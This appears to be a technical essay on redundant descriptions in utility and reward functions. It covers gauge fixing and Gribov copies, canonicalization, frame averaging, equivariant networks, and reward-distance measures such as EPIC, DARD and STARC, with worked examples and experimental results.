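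Recent work has made the stricter choice easier to approximate, but ties remain. Terin (2026), in *A regulated zero-temperature construction of the Fundamental Modular Region*, averages over all copies Aᵢ on an orbit with weights proportional to exp(−βFᵢ), where Fᵢ is half the integral of |Aᵢ|². As β grows, the average approaches the value at the absolute minimum, or the mean over the minima if several tie. If a utility were evaluated this way, its jump near a tie between two copies would become a steep but continuous change at finite β, and the jump would return in the limit. Pereira writes that there is no practical way to restrict the continuum theory to this region. Terin's proposal is compatible with that because it takes the large-β limit on a finite lattice, where an absolute minimum always exists, and removes the lattice last.

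Other results concern where the construction applies. *Examples of infinitesimal Gribov copies in the presence of planar boundaries* (2026) finds nearby copies when plane boundaries impose conditions on the fields, but leaves copies related by finite transformations for later study. *A Lorentzian Gribov no-pole condition for Yang-Mills theory* (2026) points out that minimising over all of spacetime makes sense only if time is treated like another direction of space. With a true time direction, the integral has no lower bound along an orbit, although one could still minimise over space at a fixed time.

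Physicists can often tolerate leftover copies. *Study of some properties of deconfined matter* (2025) reports a conjecture that copies inside the Gribov region have no significant effect on calculations. Leftover copies are a bigger problem for a utility that is not invariant, because different ways of choosing among them can give different results for gauge-dependent quantities, as Maas (2010) notes in *On gauge fixing*.

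### A utility that jumps

Two points in a plane are enough to produce the problem. Write their positions as complex numbers z₁ and z₂, and let rotations about the centre be redundant. To fix the gauge, rotate the plane until z₁ is a positive real number. Let U be the real part of z₂. The induced utility is

Uₛ = Re(z₂ z̄₁)/|z₁|,

where z̄₁ is the complex conjugate of z₁. It measures how far z₂ lies from the centre in the direction of z₁.

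Let z₂ = 1. If z₁ = 0.001, no rotation is needed and the utility is 1. If z₁ = −0.001, the rule rotates the plane by half a turn, which takes z₂ to −1, and the utility is −1. At z₁ = 0 the rule does not select a rotation, and no value assigned there would remove the jump.

Dym and colleagues prove that no rule for this case is continuous, as part of a more general result about sets of points. The pairs with |z₁|² + |z₂|² = 1 form S³, and their orbits form an ordinary sphere. A continuous rule would map that sphere into S³, where it could shrink continuously to a point. Applying π throughout the shrinking would then shrink the sphere of orbits to a point within itself, which is impossible.

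Another rule can still suit this particular U. If we rotate until z₂ is positive, the induced utility is |z₂|, which is continuous everywhere even though the rule fails at z₂ = 0. But an agent with this utility no longer cares where z₁ is. Another option is Re(z₂ z̄₁), which is continuous and invariant and has the same sign as Uₛ. It suits an agent that cares less about the direction of z₁ as z₁ approaches the centre.

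### Patches and restricted domains

Singer suggested covering the space of orbits with overlapping patches, using a continuous gauge on each, and combining the results with smooth weights that add up to 1. This works for integrals of invariant quantities, because the gauges give the same values where patches overlap. He added that the method would be useful only if someone could make the patches explicit.

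For the two points this is easy. Use the first gauge where z₁ is not zero and the second where z₂ is not zero, with weights proportional to |z₁|² and |z₂|². When z₂ = 1, moving z₁ from 0.001 to −0.001 now lowers the utility only from 1 to 0.999998. But the two gauges disagree about U, so the combination is a new utility, and it can rank outcomes differently:

| Outcome | First gauge | Combined patches |
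|---|---|---|
| z₁ = −1, z₂ = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = −½ | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The second outcome has higher utility under the first gauge, but the first outcome has higher utility under the combination. Other weights would give other utilities. Machine-learning researchers construct such weights systematically, in what they call weighted frames.

Restricting the domain keeps the original values. If z₁ stays at least 0.1 from the centre and |z₂| = 1, an error of 0.001 in z₁ changes Uₛ by at most about 0.01. Removing only the point z₁ = 0 would make Uₛ continuous but leave it arbitrarily steep near that point. An agent can't make an outcome impossible by declining to assign it a value, so the restriction needs factual grounds for ruling out the excluded outcomes.

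Van Baal describes a physical case in which that support depends on the strength of the Yang–Mills coupling. When the coupling is weak, the quantum state in his box is concentrated near zero potential, and the energies hardly depend on how the boundary points are identified. At stronger coupling, the state spreads out to the boundary, and the identifications change the energies drastically.

### Choice under small errors

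The remaining reply is to accept the jump. For an agent that calculates expected utility, this can be harmless. Suppose z₂ = 1 and the agent places z₁ on the horizontal axis, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.001. Its utility is Uₛ − |z₁|, so it wants z₁ close to the centre but on the positive side. If it aims at a, the expected value of Uₛ is the probability of landing on the right minus the probability of landing on the left,

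2Φ(a/0.001) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is continuous in a. The best aim is about 0.0037, which gives an expected utility of 0.996 out of a possible 1. The agent leaves a small margin, and the jump costs it very little. More generally, errors with a probability density smooth out a jump at a single point, although expected utility can still change quickly near it.

The jump matters more if the agent evaluates its best estimate as though it were exact. Suppose it can't move z₁, which it measures at 0.0005 with the same size of error, and its utility is Uₛ. Evaluating the estimate gives 1, but the expected utility is about 0.38 if the measurement is the agent's only evidence about z₁. The agent would therefore wrongly refuse a guaranteed utility of 0.6 if offered it instead.

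Even a correct calculation can lead the agent to devote too many resources to gathering information. Suppose its estimate of z₁ is exactly 0, so that keeping the outcome has an expected utility of 0, and it can exchange the outcome for a guaranteed utility of 0. If it learned the sign of z₁ before choosing, it could keep the outcome when the utility is 1 and exchange it when the utility is −1, for an expected utility of 0.5. The measurement therefore adds 0.5 however small the error in the estimate already is. With a continuous utility, the measurement's value would approach 0 as the error did.

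Spending resources to learn which side of a jump in utility a state is on makes sense when the jump corresponds to something real, such as which side of a ridge a boulder will roll down. It makes no sense for the dial. An agent that valued the fractional part would spend resources to learn whether the reading was just below or just above zero, and would stop doing so if its designers had put the cut somewhere else.

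## Averaging and invariant features: methods from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers encounter redundant descriptions when they train neural networks on coordinates. A molecule's energy doesn't depend on its orientation, but a standard network takes a list of atomic positions as input, and rotating the molecule changes the numbers in that list. The network's predictions can therefore depend on the choice of axes, as V depended on the choice of origin. Researchers have developed general methods for turning an arbitrary function f of descriptions into an invariant one, and we can apply them to utility functions.

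### Four methods

*Group averaging* replaces f by its mean over each orbit,

f_avg(x) = ∫ f(g⁻¹x) dg,

where dg spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the group. For a finite group, this means adding up the values for all the transformations and dividing by their number. The cost grows with the group. Ten interchangeable objects have 3,628,800 orderings, and a continuous group requires an approximation or an exact integral.

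*Frame averaging*, which Puny and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages over a smaller set of transformations F(x) that depends on the description. Dym and colleagues give the condition it must satisfy, F(gx) = gF(x), and the resulting function,

f_frame(x) = (1/|F(x)|) Σ f(g⁻¹x), summed over g in F(x).

The condition guarantees that every description in an orbit leads to the same list of transformed descriptions g⁻¹x, and so to the same average. For example, the direction in which a cloud of points in the plane is most spread out picks out a line, but not which way to point along it. A frame can include both rotations that make the line horizontal. If F(x) is always the whole group, frame averaging is group averaging. If F(x) always has one member, it is gauge fixing, or canonicalization. (Canonicalizing a reward function is different, since it removes redundancy in the function instead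 of in its inputs.)

*Learned canonicalization*, which Kaba and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a second network to choose the representative. This network outputs a transformation h(x), which must satisfy h(gx) = gh(x), and f is then evaluated at h(x)⁻¹x. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that the method works with any f if h meets this condition. For rotations in space, the second network typically outputs vectors, which a standard procedure turns into perpendicular axes.

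The fourth method, which Villar and colleagues developed in 2021, computes *invariant features* and gives the network only those. If rotations and reflections of a set of vectors about a fixed centre are redundant, the inner products of all pairs form a complete set of invariants. If only rotations are redundant, the set must also include determinants, which distinguish left-handed from right-handed arrangements.

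### One utility under several methods

In the earlier example, two points z₁ and z₂ lie in a plane whose rotations about the centre are redundant, and U = Re z₂. We write r₂ for the distance of z₂ from the centre and α for the angle between the points. Averaging U over all rotations gives 0, because a half turn reverses the sign of U. The table compares averaging with two other methods for outcome A (z₁ = 1, z₂ = −2) and outcome B (z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1).

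| Method | Induced utility | A | B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all rotations | 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| Rotate until z₁ is positive | r₂ cos α | −2 | 1 | B |
| Take the maximum over the orbit | r₂ | 2 | 1 | A |

The machine learning method closest to the last row is probably the one in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025), which chooses a transformation for each input by optimizing a score. If the score is U itself, the result is the maximum of U over the orbit.

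Using invariant features requires someone to write a new utility function or fit one to examples of what people prefer, because the method does not convert U into an invariant function. In this example, |z₁|², |z₂|² and the complex number z₂z̄₁ form a complete set of invariant features. Re z₂ is not a function of these features, so it has to be replaced with one that is, such as Re(z₂z̄₁). The method only ensures that the new function is invariant.

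Whether 0 is the correct answer depends on where U came from. If its designers wanted z₂ on the right and nothing in the world marks the right, the agent has nothing to pursue, so 0 is correct. If they always drew z₁ on the right, averaging discards what they meant, and aligning z₁ recovers it.

Averaging also depends on the scale of the utility function. Both exp(Re z₂) and −exp(−Re z₂) rank descriptions in the same order as Re z₂. The average of the first is I₀(r₂), where I₀ is a Bessel function that rises from 1 at the centre to 1.27 at distance 1 and 2.28 at distance 2, so it favours having z₂ far from the centre. The average of the second is −I₀(r₂), which favours having z₂ close to the centre. The results differ because averaging treats the orientation as a fair lottery, so an agent's attitude to risk matters. An increasing change of scale doesn't change the rankings given by the other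 two methods in the table.

### What survives averaging

Group averaging is a *projection*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. It leaves every invariant function unchanged. Averaging splits U into an invariant part and a remainder whose mean over each orbit is zero. If the probability distribution over descriptions is invariant, these parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of U is the sum of their variances.

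For example, let x be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let x and −x describe the same situation, and let U = x + x². The average of U over the orbit of x is x², and the remainder is x.

| x | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = x + x² | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Invariant part, x² | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Remainder, x | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

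Averaging keeps just under half of the variance of U and none of the variance of Re z₂. The averaged function is the invariant function closest to U in mean squared difference, which is 2.5 here. Gauge fixing is also a projection, but it can change U more. Choosing the positive representative gives |x| + x², whose mean squared difference from U is 5.

If every act leaves x and −x equally likely, the agent gets the same expected utilities from U as from its average, as with the two means of 2.5. It can therefore maximize U without its choices depending on the redundancy. This no longer holds once the agent learns which description it has. It then assigns utility 6 if x = 2 and utility 2 if x = −2, although both describe the same situation.

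The maximum over the orbit also leaves invariant functions unchanged, but it is not linear. The utilities x and −x each have the orbit maximum |x|. An agent that took the maximum of each component of its utility and then added the maxima would get 2|x| instead of the maximum of their sum, which is 0.

*Data augmentation*, or training on transformed data, can unintentionally produce a similar average. Suppose people score descriptions with U, and a designer adds randomly rotated copies with the same scores. If the network minimizes squared error, its best prediction for a description is the mean score over its orbit, weighted by how often people scored each description in the orbit. This prediction is 0 if people scored all orientations of the two points equally often, and r₂ cos α if they only scored descriptions with z₁ on the right. Augmentation can therefore recover an unstated convention,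 provided the convention affected which descriptions people scored.

### Why translations have no average

A *compact* group, such as the rotations or the permutations of a finite set, has exactly one probability measure that the group leaves unchanged, and this measure supplies the weight dg. The group of translations is not compact (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*) and has no such measure.

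To see why, suppose there were one for shifts of the line. The shifts between n and n + 1 would have the same probability p for every integer n. These intervals cover all the shifts without overlapping, so infinitely many copies of p would have to add up to 1. But they add up to 0 if p is 0 and to infinity otherwise.

We could average over shifts between −L and L and then let L grow. For V(x) = −x₁², the average is −x₁² − L²/3. It still depends on the origin for every finite L, and in the limit it is minus infinity for every outcome. For a utility that is 1 if the first body is to the right of the origin and 0 otherwise, the limit is ½, or ⅔ if the shifts range from −L to 2L. Each of these limits is the same for every outcome, so the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

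The usual remedy is to fix a gauge for the translations, for instance by putting the centre of mass at the origin, and average only over the remaining transformations. Boosts pose the same problem. Favaro, Gerhartz and colleagues (2025) note in *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations* that no normalized probability density is invariant under the Lorentz group, the rotations and boosts of special relativity. They therefore give their program for generating particle collisions the directions of time and of the particle beam as extra inputs, so that only rotations about the beam are still redundant.

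### Point clouds and continuity

Averaging over a compact group preserves continuity. Averaging over a frame can break it, as canonicalization did for the utility that jumped at z₁ = 0. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel ask how large a frame must be to avoid this for *point clouds*, which are lists of n points in d dimensions. The table summarizes their results, and its last two columns give the number of transformations that a continuity-preserving frame needs, first when all have equal weight and then when the weights can vary.

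| Redundancy | Continuous canonicalization? | Equal weights | Varying weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Permutations, with n and d at least 2 | no | all n! | (n − 1)d are enough if no points coincide |
| Rotations, with n ≥ d ≥ 2 | no | no finite number, proved for d = 2 | n(n − 1)…(n − d + 2) are enough |

Permutations of points on a line are an exception, because sorting the points from left to right is continuous. Two points on a line can exchange places only by meeting, and when they meet their order makes no difference. In a plane, one point can pass above the other without meeting it, and sorting by horizontal position, with ties broken by height, then reverses their order abruptly.

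The argument that only the full set of n! orderings will do has three steps.

1. A frame F(x) is a finite set of permutations. If it preserves continuity for every f, it cannot change under small movements of distinct points, since some f would then jump.
2. In two or more dimensions, we can move any arrangement of distinct points into any other without collisions. F is therefore the same set everywhere.
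3. Relabelling the points by g must turn F into gF. Since F does not change, F = gF for every g, and only the whole group satisfies this.

This failure doesn't depend on symmetric arrangements, because distinct labelled points have a trivial stabiliser. For rotations, Dym and colleagues argue that the quotient map has no continuous right inverse. Their bound is exact, since a continuous rule exists when there are fewer than d points. For instance, one point in a plane can always be rotated onto the positive horizontal axis.

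The jump can matter in practice when an input is nearly symmetric. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of a sphere with a tiny dent that determines the chosen axes. Moving the dent hardly changes the shape, but it can rotate the axes by a large angle. They add that chosen frames usually withstand random disturbances of the input, especially after training on noisy data.

### Weighted frames

A *weighted frame* lets the weight of a transformation vary with the description and fall to zero before the transformation becomes ill-defined. For n points in the plane, written as complex numbers Z = (z₁, …, zₙ), Dym and colleagues use the n rotations that make each point positive in turn. The new function is

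Σᵢ wᵢ(Z) f(z̄ᵢZ/|zᵢ|).

The weight wᵢ depends on the ratio of point i's distance from the centre to the farthest point's distance, and is zero if this ratio is below a chosen threshold η. The weights add up to 1. When every point is at the centre, the rotations are arbitrary, but this is harmless because every rotation leaves that description unchanged.

Suppose η is ½ and the weights, before we divide them by their sum, rise in a straight line from 0 at a ratio of ½ to 1 at a ratio of 1. For U = Re z₂, the weighted frame then gives

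- r₂, if z₁ is at most half as far from the centre as z₂;
- r₂(1 + cos α)/2, if they are equally far;
- r₂ cos α, if z₁ is at least twice as far.

This utility is continuous everywhere and stays constant as z₁ passes through the centre. Like the combined patches, though, it is a new utility. The agent ignores the direction of z₁ whenever z₁ is close to the centre, and the designer decides how close by choosing η.

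For permutations, the construction sorts the points along several fixed directions. The weight of each sorted order is proportional to the smallest gap between points in that direction, so it vanishes when two points tie. If no two of the n points in d dimensions coincide, almost any (n − 1)d directions include at least one that separates all the points. Ten distinct points in three-dimensional space require 27 orderings instead of 3,628,800. If points may coincide, the construction uses all directions, which requires more orderings, roughly n²⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ at most for large n.

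They tested these frames on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They turned each image into 100 points in random order and trained a small network to recognize the digit.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No invariance | 25.5% |
| Sorting along one axis | 85.6% |
| Weighted frames, 1 sampled ordering at test time | 74.2–75.5% |
| Weighted frames, 25 sampled orderings at test time | 88.4–88.7% |
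| Group averaging, 25 sampled orderings at test time | 22.6% |

Group averaging failed because it sampled only 25 of the 100! possible orderings, so the average was hardly invariant. Continuity helped by only about three percentage points over plain sorting, and only with enough samples. The frame that averages over all directions did slightly better than the one with fixed directions.

### Experiments on built-in symmetry

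If an agent has to learn its utility function from examples, how efficiently it learns also matters. The available experiments concern physical quantities already known to be invariant or to rotate with the system. They show how efficiently each method learns such a target, but they can't show which invariant utility to aim for.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. For each kind, the error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. The last column is calculated from γ.

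| Network | γ | Fall in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| Symmetric, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| Symmetric, using invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| Symmetric, using higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 60% |

The advantage of the symmetric networks therefore grew with scale. However, the last three networks are all symmetric and still differ a lot from one another, so symmetry can't explain the whole advantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained the first network on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Augmentation prevented overfitting but left γ at about 0.14. An extra penalty for violating the symmetry did not change γ either. They did not test frame averaging or canonicalization.

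Earlier results were more favourable to augmentation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends et al., 2024) found that, for interactions between rigid bodies, augmentation could match the data efficiency of built-in symmetry given enough passes through the data. However, the symmetric networks performed better at every compute budget tested.

Such comparisons are difficult because symmetric networks usually differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. *Local canonicalization* reduces this problem by giving each particle or atom its own coordinate frame, chosen from its surroundings, and passing the results to an ordinary network. *Lorentz Local Canonicalization* (2025) points out that the same program can also implement the alternatives. Giving every particle the original frame removes the symmetry, and giving them all the same random frame amounts to data augmentation.

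Favaro and colleagues used this approach to predict how likely a quark and an antiquark are to produce a Z boson and four gluons. With 100 million simulated collisions and three training runs per method, the mean squared error was 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ without symmetry, 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ with one canonical frame for the whole collision, and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a frame for each particle. Augmentation helped when data was limited, but with the most data it did no better than the network without symmetry.

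The local frames worked only if the particles could exchange vectors or tensors, translated from one frame to another. When they could exchange only plain numbers, the error rose to 40, which is worse than with no symmetry. A simpler network that received only the invariant products of the particles' momenta also did badly, with an error of 137 after training on 10 million collisions. That network also had to learn that gluons are interchangeable, so the invariant features may not be the only cause of its high error.

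*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) compared local canonicalization, which builds in the symmetry, with augmentation on QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, using the same architecture for both. The augmented network was sometimes more accurate when there was little data, but the error fell faster with built-in symmetry as data increased. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), which concerns the alignment of molecules in images, found that augmentation improved ordinary networks but the symmetric ones still did better.

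In a smaller experiment, *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested what happens when the designer chooses the wrong group. Adly trained networks to classify points in a ring whose labels repeat n times around the circle, with n between 1 and 12. One network averaged its output over the n correct rotations. Another averaged over n rotations spaced at 0.7 times the correct angle, and it needed more data than a network with no built-in symmetry. Adly is most confident in this result. His estimate of how much data the correct symmetry saves is too uncertain to confirm the theoretical prediction that it reduces the data needed by a factor of n.

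Adly also trained a network by averaging over the correct rotations but evaluated it on single descriptions. This network failed to reach 80% accuracy in cases where the symmetric network did. When he averaged at evaluation too, the two networks performed identically because both then computed the same average throughout. For a learned utility function, this suggests averaging both during training and when the agent evaluates outcomes.

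## Redundancy in the utility function itself

Two utility functions can give different numbers to every outcome and still lead an agent to the same choices. The redundancy is then in the function rather than in its input descriptions. As with bodies on a line, we need to know which changes make no difference before we can choose a representative. Which changes these are depends on the choices the utility function must determine.

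### What preferences determine

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function U. Another function U′ represents the same preferences exactly when

U′(x) = aU(x) + b, with a > 0.

To see why there is no further freedom, let B be the best outcome and W the worst, and suppose the agent prefers B to W. For any outcome x, some probability p makes the agent indifferent between x and a lottery that yields B with probability p and W otherwise. Every utility function for these preferences then satisfies U(x) = pU(B) + (1 − p)U(W). The preferences determine p, so only U(B) and U(W) remain to be chosen.

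We could fix the utilities of two options at 1 and 0. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes another convention for a finite set of options, which gives one chosen option utility 0 and makes the squares of all the utilities add up to 1. The utility functions that meet these conditions form a sphere, and a separate point represents an agent that is indifferent between all the options. As with the origin when the unit of length was arbitrary, any quantity that depends only on preferences and is continuous at that point must be constant.

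Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in the lotteries as given. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent has preferences between propositions, such as "it will rain", and both its probabilities P and its desirabilities V have to come from those preferences. For incompatible propositions X and Y,

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Ethan Bolker's uniqueness theorem for this theory leaves more freedom. The same preferences also fit

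V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),  P′ = P·(cV + d),

provided that ad − bc > 0, that cV + d is positive for every proposition with positive probability, and that it equals 1 for the proposition that is certainly true. If c is 0, this is the affine freedom again. Otherwise probability and desirability change together. The averaging rule survives because P′V′ = P(aV + b), so P′ and P′V′ still add up over incompatible propositions. The table takes a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = ½.

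| Weather | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Cloud | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rain | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Both pairs rank all propositions about the weather in the same order. For example, "sun or rain" has desirability 0 under both, the same as cloud. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine whether it considers rain as likely as sun, or only a third as likely but three times as bad as sun is good. The extra freedom disappears if desirability is unbounded both above and below, since any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative.

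### Potential shaping and S′-redistribution

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) each time action a takes it from state s to state s′. Its *return* is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value J is its expected return.

*Potential shaping* picks a bounded function Φ of states and replaces R with

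R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is ½ and an agent in state A can move to C directly or through B. Once in C, it stays there. Let Φ be 2 at A, 10 at B and 0 at C.

| | A→B | B→C | A→C | C→C | Value of going through B | Value of going straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 + ½·6 = 4 | 3 |
| R′ | 4 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 4 − ½·4 = 2 | 1 |

Shaping lowers both values by 2, which is Φ(A), so the agent still prefers to go through B. The potential at B adds ½·10 when the agent arrives, and subtracts 10 one step later, when rewards count half as much. The same cancellation happens at every state along any route. Over T steps, shaping changes the return by

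γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

and the first term vanishes as T grows. What remains depends only on the starting state, which no policy can affect.

Skalse and colleagues point out that potential shaping and positive scaling of rewards correspond exactly to affine changes in the return of whole histories, where the constant can differ between starting states. Under R, starting in B is better than starting in A (6 versus 4), but under R′ it is worse (−4 versus 2). Designers who used the reward to decide where to place the agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two "equivalent" rewards.

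*S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for particular next states without changing the expected reward of any action in any state. Suppose the agent in A can also jump, landing in B or C with equal probability. A reward of 3 for either landing has the same expected value as a reward of 6 for B and 0 for C. If the jump later reached B nine times out of ten, the expected rewards would be 3 and 5.4. A transition that can't happen may have any reward.

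Skalse and colleagues quote a theorem that two rewards order all policies in a given environment the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. The group of such transformations is smaller if the environment may change. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and that adding any other term to the reward changes them for some reward and some environment.

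An agent's behaviour does not fully reveal how it ranks policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B will still go to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite state. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we should expect some ambiguity of this kind to be irreducible when we infer rewards from behaviour.

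### EPIC and the problem of impossible transitions

Researchers who train a reward function on human judgments want to know how far it is from the right one. Comparing the numbers directly would treat R and R′ above as different. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which first replaces each reward with a canonical representative:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

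The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers the rewards for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes a constant.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so EPIC removes that redundancy too.

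Gleave and colleagues compared several learned rewards with the true reward in a maze whose goal lay behind a wall. They trained a policy on each reward and measured the policy's return under the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random actions | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
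| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Low EPIC distances were associated with good returns, even after the researchers moved the wall. The exception was Mirage, a reward they designed to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random actions seldom reach that state, so Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward stayed low until the coverage included a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

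The averages in C(R) also include transitions that cannot happen, such as moving from C back to A in the three-state example. Including them makes sense if the environment might change, but a learned reward has no training data on impossible transitions, so its values there can be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tested a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and was random noise elsewhere. In an environment with bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 under random actions, although policies trained on it did well.

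Their alternative, DARD, averages over next states drawn from a model of the environment, and it gave that reward a distance of 0. In a robot-arm task with random-action coverage, EPIC also placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the truth (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182), although the policies trained on them scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly. DARD works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because noise dominates the comparison.

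Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original. One of its terms depends on s and s′ jointly, which potential shaping can't produce. Shaping the original reward doesn't change the transformed reward, but the transformed reward need not belong to the original's orbit, so computing it isn't gauge fixing in the strict sense. Applying the transformation again can also change the result.

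### STARC and regret

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances for a given environment. It removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale, in three steps:

1. Replace R with a canonical reward c(R), using a linear rule that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide c(R) by its size, as measured by some norm, unless c(R) is zero.
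3. Measure the distance between the results.

One canonical reward uses the value V^π(s) of following a fixed policy π from state s:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ is now the next state that the environment actually produces. This is how much better it is to take action a and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The next table applies EPIC's rule and this one to the three-state example. For EPIC, all states are equally likely and R is 0 on impossible moves. For STARC, π goes straight to C.

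| Canonical form of both R and R′ | A→B | B→C | A→C | C→C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 1/9 | 31/9 | 10/9 | −5/9 |
| STARC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has one decision, and the STARC form shows only that going through B is better by 1. If π went through B instead, the canonical reward would be −1 for A→C and 0 elsewhere. The numbers depend on π, as coordinates depend on a gauge, but the preference is the same.

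The advantage of canonical rewards is that distances between them can limit *regret*, the true value lost by optimizing the wrong reward. For rewards R_A and R_B with optimal policies π_A and π_B, Gleave and colleagues proved that

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ).

The constant K is large if the policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 40,000, so the factor in front of ‖R_A‖₂ can be as large as 64 million. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it may be too loose to be informative at the distances measured in practice.

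Its right-hand side is also not invariant, because shaping can make the norm ‖R_A‖₂ as large as we like without changing the regret. Skalse and colleagues make a related objection, that a loss should be compared with the difference between the best and worst achievable values. They proved that for every STARC distance d there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

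J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

They also proved a lower bound of the same form. For any two rewards, some pair of policies produces a loss at least proportional to the distance. Any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors, so in this sense the choice of canonical reward and norm is harmless. No single distance can have such a lower bound in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, where the choice of policy makes no difference.

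In practice the constant factors matter. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same kind of norm. Changing the norms used with EPIC's canonical rewards could reduce the correlation to 0.052. STARC was hard to estimate in a continuous environment, where the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates still increased in the expected order, from the shaped copy to a reward with a second target (1.26), a random reward (1.38) and the negated reward (1.71).

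### Later work on reward distances

Both EPIC and DARD need many sampled transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, simulated a constant reward with random shaping in an environment with eight states. EPIC's canonical value for a given transition was the same in every trial when all transitions were sampled, but varied with a standard deviation of 7.36 when about 77% were missing. Their method, SRRD, adds further averages to reduce the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. When they used the distances to identify which agent a reward belonged to, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24.

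The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a low EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that distance did not predict how well trained policies scored when language models wrote the rewards for robot-control tasks and revised them after seeing the results. The rank correlations between distance and score were −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks. On one set of tasks, the language models' rewards were at an EPIC distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

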